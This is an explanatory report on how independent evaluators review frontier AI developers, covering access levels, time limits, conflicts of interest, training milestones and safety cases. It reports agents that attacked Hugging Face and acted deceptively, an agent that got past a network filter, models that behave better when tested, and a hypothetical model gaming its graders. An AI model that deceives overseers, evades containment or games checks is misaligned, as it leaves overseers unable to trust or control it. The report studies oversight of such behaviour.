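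| AL3 | All of the model's inner workings, the right to retrain it, and comprehensive information | How dangerous the model might be if someone stole or altered it | Whether the company's staff and procedures keep it under control |
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it taken on trust | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The company as a whole manages its risks well |
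| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | The company's practices appear to match its claims | The claims would survive if the company had hidden something |
| AAL-3 | Direct checks on most of what matters | The main claims hold, with few assumptions | The company has not deceived them about anything serious |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check for deception itself | The company has not deceived them in a way that matters | The company is safe from dangers that nobody can yet test for |

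Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a large jump in ability, and they suggest AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. A stage gate is such a decision, so its reviewers would need the deepest access, but outside evaluators often get only the shallowest. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best current practice and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Even a completely honest company therefore can't get an auditor to certify that it has hidden nothing important.

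Reviewers with only a few days mostly have to run tests they already have. With a month, they can design tests for the particular model, find the mistakes in them and rerun them. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He told NPR that he expects this to get worse.

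Even with good access and enough time, reviewers need the expertise to interpret the results correctly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions and the raw text of its reasoning. METR still found that its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. A less experienced team might have missed the cheating and published a single estimate with too much confidence. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and evaluators have no reliable way to prevent this.

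### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of a review short of time and people is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation's limitations at length in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI first offered the three of them two days on its premises, at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in what they had seen, it invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300. They significantly expanded and revised the report after each return visit. Until the third visit, for instance, they thought a term that the agents used constantly referred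 to a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been less detailed and partly wrong.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. The reviewers did not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

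The reviewers also could not query the unreleased model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. A transcript records what an agent did on one occasion, but to find out why, the reviewers would have wanted to rerun the model with different instructions and see whether its behaviour changed.

Their biggest problem was the amount of reading. Many transcripts were many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the average was only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, or about 65 years of full-time work.

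The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often took the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The reviewers checked what they could, but they had to rely substantially on the analysis and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt later wrote on X that Sol's output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

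Some of the reviewers' checks were more dependable. To estimate how much of the agents' communication they could account for, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity, which is better evidence of completeness than a general assurance from OpenAI. The report's counts therefore probably deserve more trust than its descriptions of what the agents were trying to do.

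Wijk and colleagues say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Future reviewers could at least have a model from another developer read the same transcripts, and read for themselves the passages where the two models disagree. OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a rival, but the reviewers could run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's computers.

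### Whether a small team can do more than sample

Current teams are larger than that one but still small. Six METR employees work at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, covering training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks there.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and calls what such teams produce "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement in the same article as the kind of oversight people have been asking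 for, but doesn't address the size of the team.

Krell is right that six people can only sample, but a sample can provide assurance about common problems. Suppose a company has 10,000 incident reports and 5 per cent of them contain a serious problem. A reviewer who reads 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The chance would be almost the same with a million reports, so six people could do this at a company of any size. But if only one of the 10,000 reports describes a catastrophic problem, a reviewer who reads 60 will miss it more than 99 times in 100.

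The calculation also assumes that the reviewers choose the sample. If the company chooses the 60 reports, the reviewers may learn very little about the other 9,940. The right to pick at random from a complete list may therefore help METR more than a seventh person would.

A Gateway review by three people over four days takes 12 person-days. The investigation at OpenAI took 18 person-days on site, and Apollo's team will have about 500 if all six members work full time. Gateway reviewers can manage with so little time because they leave the technical checks to others, but AI evaluators often have to produce the technical evidence themselves.

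The resident bank inspectors to whom Anthropic compares METR have much stronger powers. American examiners have a legal right to examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and the bank pays for them through a compulsory levy. They can also draw on decades of past examinations. Neither Gateway reviewers nor METR's staff have that combination of legal power, secure funding and experience.

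The record of bank supervision is still a reason not to expect too much from reviewers. In 2012, American regulators had roughly 110 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. The bank employed about 260,000 people, so there was one examiner for every 2,400 employees. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, METR would have one evaluator for every 830, but counting employees understates the work at a company where thousands of AI agents can be active at once. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 31 supervisory warnings were still unresolved, so its examiners had found many problems but hadn't made the bank fix them.

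### Who chooses the reviewers

NISTA chooses the team for the British reviews it arranges. In Western Australia, the Gateway unit finds the reviewers but agrees their appointment with the programme's owner, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Gateway Stages*. An owner who has heard that a reviewer is harsh can therefore ask for somebody else without giving the real reason.

AI developers choose the organisations that review them, and OpenAI often approves the individual members as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These would help with access and publication, but a company could still pick the firm that had found the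 fewest problems at its rivals.

### Who pays them

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and relies on donations, including $17 million raised in 2024 by the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists. But it accepts free use of the models it studies, and the investigation at OpenAI alone used credits worth about $400,000. METR has disclosed that this help and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

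Donations have drawbacks too. They can stop, and a donor may hold shares in an AI company or have strong views about the dangers of AI. Even with money from a neutral source, METR would still depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a hostile report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

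Commercial reviewers have a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would provide embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated the principle that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The same post named Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators.

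Accenture's size may not protect its independence from Anthropic, because a client that is small for the whole firm can still matter a great deal to one part of it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's fees of about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of them for consulting, were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was an enormous client for the Houston office that did the audit. The Accenture staff who assess Anthropic's safeguards may likewise have managers who care a great deal about selling Claude, even if the firm as a whole could do without the business.

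Reviewers' independence depends less on who pays them than on who decides whether they will work again. In Western Australia, the reviewed agency pays the reviewers, and its representative must make sure they receive the money within 30 days of sending an invoice. But the Gateway unit engages the reviewers and decides whom to propose for the next review, so an annoyed agency can't easily cut off their income.

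### Shares, friendships and future jobs

Most people with the skills to review an AI developer have worked for one or know people who do. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Only a few dozen organisations do this work. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with staff from AI companies and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the skills it needs.

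Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees of AI companies often own shares they can't sell for some time. A reviewer whose savings are in Anthropic shares has an obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic, and one with shares in OpenAI has a reason to be hard on it. A ban on owning shares only in the company under review would miss the second conflict. A stricter rule would bar reviewers from owning shares in any leading developer, or require them to give up control of those shares, but it would exclude or inconvenience many of the most capable candidates.

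Future jobs are harder to deal with, because a reviewer who hopes for an offer has nothing to disclose yet. In 2018, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that staff of the body that inspects auditors had leaked its inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms it inspected, and that one of those staff was looking for a job at KPMG at the time. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty the following year, partly for using the leaked information.

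The usual answer is a cooling-off period. For a year after they leave, senior American bank examiners can't take a job at a bank they recently examined. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes them in its protocol. A company may want one mainly to stop an evaluator from taking its secrets to a rival, but the rule protects independence only if it also covers jobs at the company the evaluator has just reviewed. A long ban could put off young researchers from becoming evaluators, since they would be giving up much better-paid work.

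### Proposed remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest firms in 2025, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what a big American company pays for its financial audit. Assessors would move to another company after a set period.

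If companies contributed to a fund that paid the reviewers, reviewers would not have to ask a company they had just criticised for their next contract. But the companies would still decide whether to let an assessor in, and after a few harsh reports they could stop contributing unless a law or a long contract prevented it. The fund would also need to exclude firms that do other business with the company under review. Otherwise it could pay Accenture to assess Anthropic while Anthropic was paying Accenture to promote Claude. Rotating reviewers could lose useful knowledge, since the investigators at OpenAI understood much more on their third visit than on their first.

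Accreditation would let a professional body examine evaluators and expel bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body created after Enron's collapse. A customer or insurer could then tell a serious evaluator from a firm that sells reassurance. But examiners need an agreed standard of good work, and Cotra's argument that the field has no settled methods applies here too. If accreditation came too early, evaluators might learn to satisfy the examiners with methods that soon went out of date. Accreditation does not guarantee good work even in a mature profession. In 2023 the accounting board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected, though it picks many of them because they are riskier.

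A regulator could instead assign the reviewer, so that the company has no say in the choice. British financial regulators can already order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person", appoint that person themselves and charge the bank for the review. An AI regulator with the same power could also guarantee access, which neither a fund nor a certificate can do. This is the most complete of the three remedies, but it needs legislation and a regulator that knows enough to choose well. It would also expose the choice to politics, since a government could send a lenient reviewer to help its national champion or a hostile one to a company it had quarrelled with.

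The regulator would still have to choose mostly from the same few dozen organisations, whose staff share friendships and former employers. Charnock and colleagues suggest in their paper on embedded assessments that several organisations could work together where one lacks the expertise. A regulator could also use such teams to reduce the influence of conflicts of interest, for instance by pairing AI specialists who know the company with nuclear or aviation assessors who have never worked in the AI industry. The outside assessors would need help with the technical evidence, but they could tell when a colleague was accepting an excuse that would be rejected if it came from a reactor operator.

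## Whether AI training has milestones at which review makes sense

Even able, independent reviewers can do little if they arrive after the decisions have been made. A railway has obvious moments for a review because its builders must finish the design before signing contracts and lay the track before running trains. But an AI developer often trains several models at once, starts new runs from old checkpoints, and uses unfinished models to help develop their successors. A team that reviews one model in March may find in May that most of the staff have moved on to another.

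The developer still makes some very large decisions at specific times. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. If OpenAI had kept increasing the size of its models as fast as before, a single run would have used around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI also needs those chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments, so managers would meet before committing that many to one run.

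### Six candidates

| Milestone | Evidence by then | What can still change | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the computing budget | Small trial runs, forecasts and the record of earlier models | Almost everything | Little before the contracts are signed |
| A fixed multiple of training compute | A checkpoint that reviewers can test | Security, monitoring and the rest of the run | Delay, and chips that need other work |
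| End of pretraining | A complete model with little further training | Later training, safeguards and who may use the model | Delay, or the whole cost of pretraining if the developer abandons the model |
| Each large reinforcement learning run | The model so far, the training tasks and the results of smaller runs | Tasks, graders, isolation and monitoring | Delay, after which the run can restart from a checkpoint |
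| First internal use | Tests of the trained model and records of its behaviour in training | The model's permissions and the work it does | Staff have to keep using an older model |
| Release | All of the above, plus experience of internal use | Safeguards, customers and the form of release | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead |

Reviewers know the least when the developer approves the budget, although that is when the developer can change the most. Budget approval is also a less useful time for review than it seems, because buying chips settles almost nothing about what the company will train. Unlike railway tunnels, which have few other uses, chips can be used for any model the company likes. The start of pretraining is a better time for review, because by then the company has chosen the model's design and size.

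Anthropic used the start of pretraining as a stage gate in late 2026, when it postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends), and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from most of the 2026 pauses. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic set that standard itself and will judge whether it has met it. The delay still put Anthropic at a significant competitive disadvantage, since leading American developers are often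 only a few months apart.

At the end of pretraining, reviewers have a complete model to examine for the first time. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities and that later methods mostly draw them out. That is a good reason to review the model at this point. But a freshly pretrained model only continues text, so reviewers may have to train it further to see what it can do.

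Before a large reinforcement learning run, reviewers can also check the tasks and graders for any that would reward cheating. During the run they can test checkpoints, which matters because a model's behaviour can change a good deal during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model said it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one phase of training. They also warn that signs of a model secretly pursuing its own aims can appear during training and then disappear. Someone who tested only the finished model could miss them.

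Stopping a run is technically easy but expensive. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, and that its September stoppage lasted 11 days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that meeting stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. In August OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, much as the invented Larkfield first tried half of its machine. Unlike a railway builder, who can't find out whether a whole tunnel will be safe by digging a tenth of it, a developer can therefore learn a lot about the next stage without fully entering it.

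Once staff start using a model, they can give it access it did not have in training, to code, internal messages and the internet. Delaying that use costs little money, because staff can carry on with an older model, but it slows the company's research. Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before a new model that advances its capabilities can help build more powerful successors, and Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 to 90 days at first. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 55 to 82 per cent of that interval, although the company could use the new model for other work during the wait.

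Reviewers have the most evidence at release, and most outside evaluations have taken place shortly before it. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, a Romanian news report, quotes Altman as saying that companies wrote their older safety policies when they worried mainly about what would happen after a finished model was released. Staff may have been using the model for months by then, but a review is still valuable, especially if the developer plans to publish the parameters, because it can't take them back.

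### Gates at fixed multiples of compute

The first company safety frameworks scheduled tests during a model's development according to "effective compute", which is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's draft that December called for tests at least every twofold increase. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that all three companies also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards proved insufficient.

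The number of review gates in a training run depends on the size of the step in effective compute between them. If a developer trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of its last one, fourfold steps give three gates, at 4, 16 and 64 times the old amount. Twofold steps give six, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times, and sixfold steps give only two, at 6 and 36 times.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online post, argues for the closer gates. Its example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given, which earlier research had found emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. According to the post, something equally important could emerge over a threefold increase or less, in which case a model could acquire it between two of Anthropic's gates.

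Spacing gates more closely has limited benefit, because most of the extra gates fall early in a run. If Larkfield's 77-day run used compute at a steady rate and finished at 100 times the total for the agency's previous model, it would reach 4 times that total on about day 3, 16 times on day 12 and 64 times on day 49. Twofold steps would add gates on about days 2, 6 and 25, but none after day 49. Under either rule, there would be no gate in the last four weeks, when the model was probably at its most capable. Larkfield would do better to test every week or two, regardless of how much compute the run has used.

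Computing power has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 used less computing for pretraining than its predecessor, according to Epoch's estimate in Transformer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A review gate tied to pretraining compute would have missed much of that progress. Effective compute is meant to account for better methods, but the developer has to estimate how much each method is worth, and could get the estimate wrong or choose a convenient figure.

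### What the companies and the EU ask for now

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework and building in safeguards earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework with American and European rules in mind. It covers the models OpenAI has deployed externally, but only some of the risks from internal use.

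Anthropic has reorganised its policy around periodic risk reports, such as those of February and August 2026. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 plans, quotes Google DeepMind's promise that internal councils will review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This approach can catch a jump in ability that needed little extra computing, but only if the company tests often enough to notice it.

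Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice choose and justify the points at which they will carry out lighter tests during a model's life. They may define these points by, for example, time, computing power used, stage of development or who has access. They must complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market, and must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office can hold a company to this schedule, though the company sets much of it. The AI Act uses computing power mainly to decide which models the strictest rules cover. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission.

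In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's scores, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain score until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. This would give reviewers a definite point at which to act, because engineers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and stop when the model reaches the agreed score.

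It is hard to know which score to choose. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Mint's *Explained* lists other weaknesses that he concedes. Developers measure perplexity on different texts, and the score does not reflect progress after pretraining. Text is also predictable only up to some unknown limit, and as models get closer to it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to bigger leaps in ability. If reviews were held at evenly spaced scores, ability would therefore increase by larger and larger amounts between them.

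Microsoft's AI chief also has doubts, saying that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* partly addresses this by suggesting that the first test should be about how easy a model is to monitor.

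### How quickly a report goes out of date

METR measures a model by the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a report based on two-month-old evidence describes a system whose successor can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long (2^(2/4)). The factor would have been nearly 2 for METR's November review of Anthropic's July models, which came out after almost four months, and it would be 8 for evidence a year old.

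Four months is a rough figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but at about 196 days since 2019. A two-month delay would then mean a factor of about 1.6 or 1.2 in task length. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, which the best models had already reached, so the trend since then is especially uncertain. A model that can handle tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

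Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model itself to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and developers keep changing its design. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who can overrule whom last longest. A reviewer could check once or twice a year whether anybody has the authority to pause a run, but a checkpoint test might need repeating within weeks.

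The British timetable would also have to change. NISTA asks for at least 12 weeks to find a review team, which is 84 of the 110 days between major models. An AI review team would have to be ready before anyone knew exactly what it would review.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because unexpected complexity at each new level of ability makes it hard to argue as rigorously about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

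*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. A training run is a strange subject for a safety case because the system it will produce doesn't exist yet. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

In practice the argument would largely be about the environment in which the model is trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies heavily on security and isolation during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and that it thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Before the run begins, reviewers can test whether the network is sealed. The incident on 20 September, when an agent got past a network filter, would have disproved any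 argument that assumed it was.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who would judge the argument. After the safety case is complete, another member of the team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every run that relies on it.

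OpenAI would also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI already expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. The monitoring needed for this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

Individual vetoes are a strong rule, because supporters of the run have to persuade every judge. The written dissent would also show a later reviewer which warnings the judges had received. But the judges all work for the company, and the head of research will usually want the run to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them, but only executives can veto the run. OpenAI's November policy also requires a safety review before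 a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but says only that its Safety Advisory Group and the committee "may" be involved in the decisions.

Mathur reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable. This would be closer to a NASA Key Decision Point than anything the companies now do themselves.

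### The case for evaluators who stay

Because AI develops quickly, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay inside the company all the time. A serious incident or a material change would prompt a targeted investigation. They regard periodic visits, with follow-up after major events, as an interim arrangement for companies that can't yet support a continuous presence.

Their main reason is that developers constantly fine-tune models, give them new tools and permissions, and update the environments in which they train. Something a visiting team examines may be gone a week later. Evaluators who stay can follow these changes and check months later that a repair still works. They also know the company's systems before something goes wrong, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to learn them during the investigation. The evaluators' checkpoint tests can run alongside training, so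 a review doesn't have to delay the run.

Critics of permanent inspection reply that inspectors who stay at one site get used to what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and government inspectors based at the plant had seen signs of the leak without grasping how serious they were. Workers found the hole during a shutdown in which they had to inspect the lid for cracks. But inspections with fixed dates can be postponed. The regulator had originally wanted this one by the end of 2001 but let the plant's owner wait until February.

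Keeping evaluators permanently present also sets no point at which anyone has to decide whether training should continue. A NASA project cannot enter its next phase until an official approves it, but an evaluator who discovers a faulty monitor in week five of a training run has to persuade somebody to interrupt the run, and managers will often be able to find a reason to wait another week. Investigations triggered by events have a related weakness, because a company may describe a change as a routine update when an evaluator would call it material.

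### Permanent evaluators and fixed decisions

A company could use both approaches. Evaluators on site would gather evidence all year. The company would need a decision, based on their latest findings, before it began pretraining, started a large reinforcement learning run or began using a new model internally. Each of these steps either commits a lot of computing or gives a model new freedom to act. A compute or perplexity limit could also trigger another decision if a run went well beyond its plan.

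Suppose Tarn, the invented AI developer, plans a ten-week reinforcement learning run. In its safety case, Tarn claims that the agents can't reach the internet, that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of forbidden actions, and that the model tries to cheat its graders in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. The evaluators have already tested all this in their ordinary work, so they need only three days to repeat the tests and write their opinion. Tarn's safety committee approves the run.

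At the end of week four, a checkpoint test finds cheating in 7 per cent of tasks. This makes one of the claims false, so the approval lapses and the run stops. Tarn spends eight days finding and removing the tasks that rewarded cheating, goes back to its checkpoint from the end of week two, and asks for approval again. Including the three days at the start and the two weeks of training to repeat, the review has added 25 days to a 70-day run. A review held only at the start would have missed the cheating, and without an agreed limit, evaluators would have had to convince Tarn's managers that 7 per cent was too much.

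A regulator or another outside body would have to agree the limits before the run, when nobody yet knows which will be inconvenient. If Tarn had set its own, it might have claimed only that the model cheats in fewer than 20 per cent of tasks, and the run would not have stopped.

The evaluators on site might also come to trust Tarn too much. To guard against this, a different organisation could give the opinion at each gate, using the resident team's evidence and a few tests of its own. Its staff would know less about Tarn's systems, but they would not have become used to accepting Tarn's explanations over the past year. They would need to be available at short notice, which would be difficult while so few organisations do this work.
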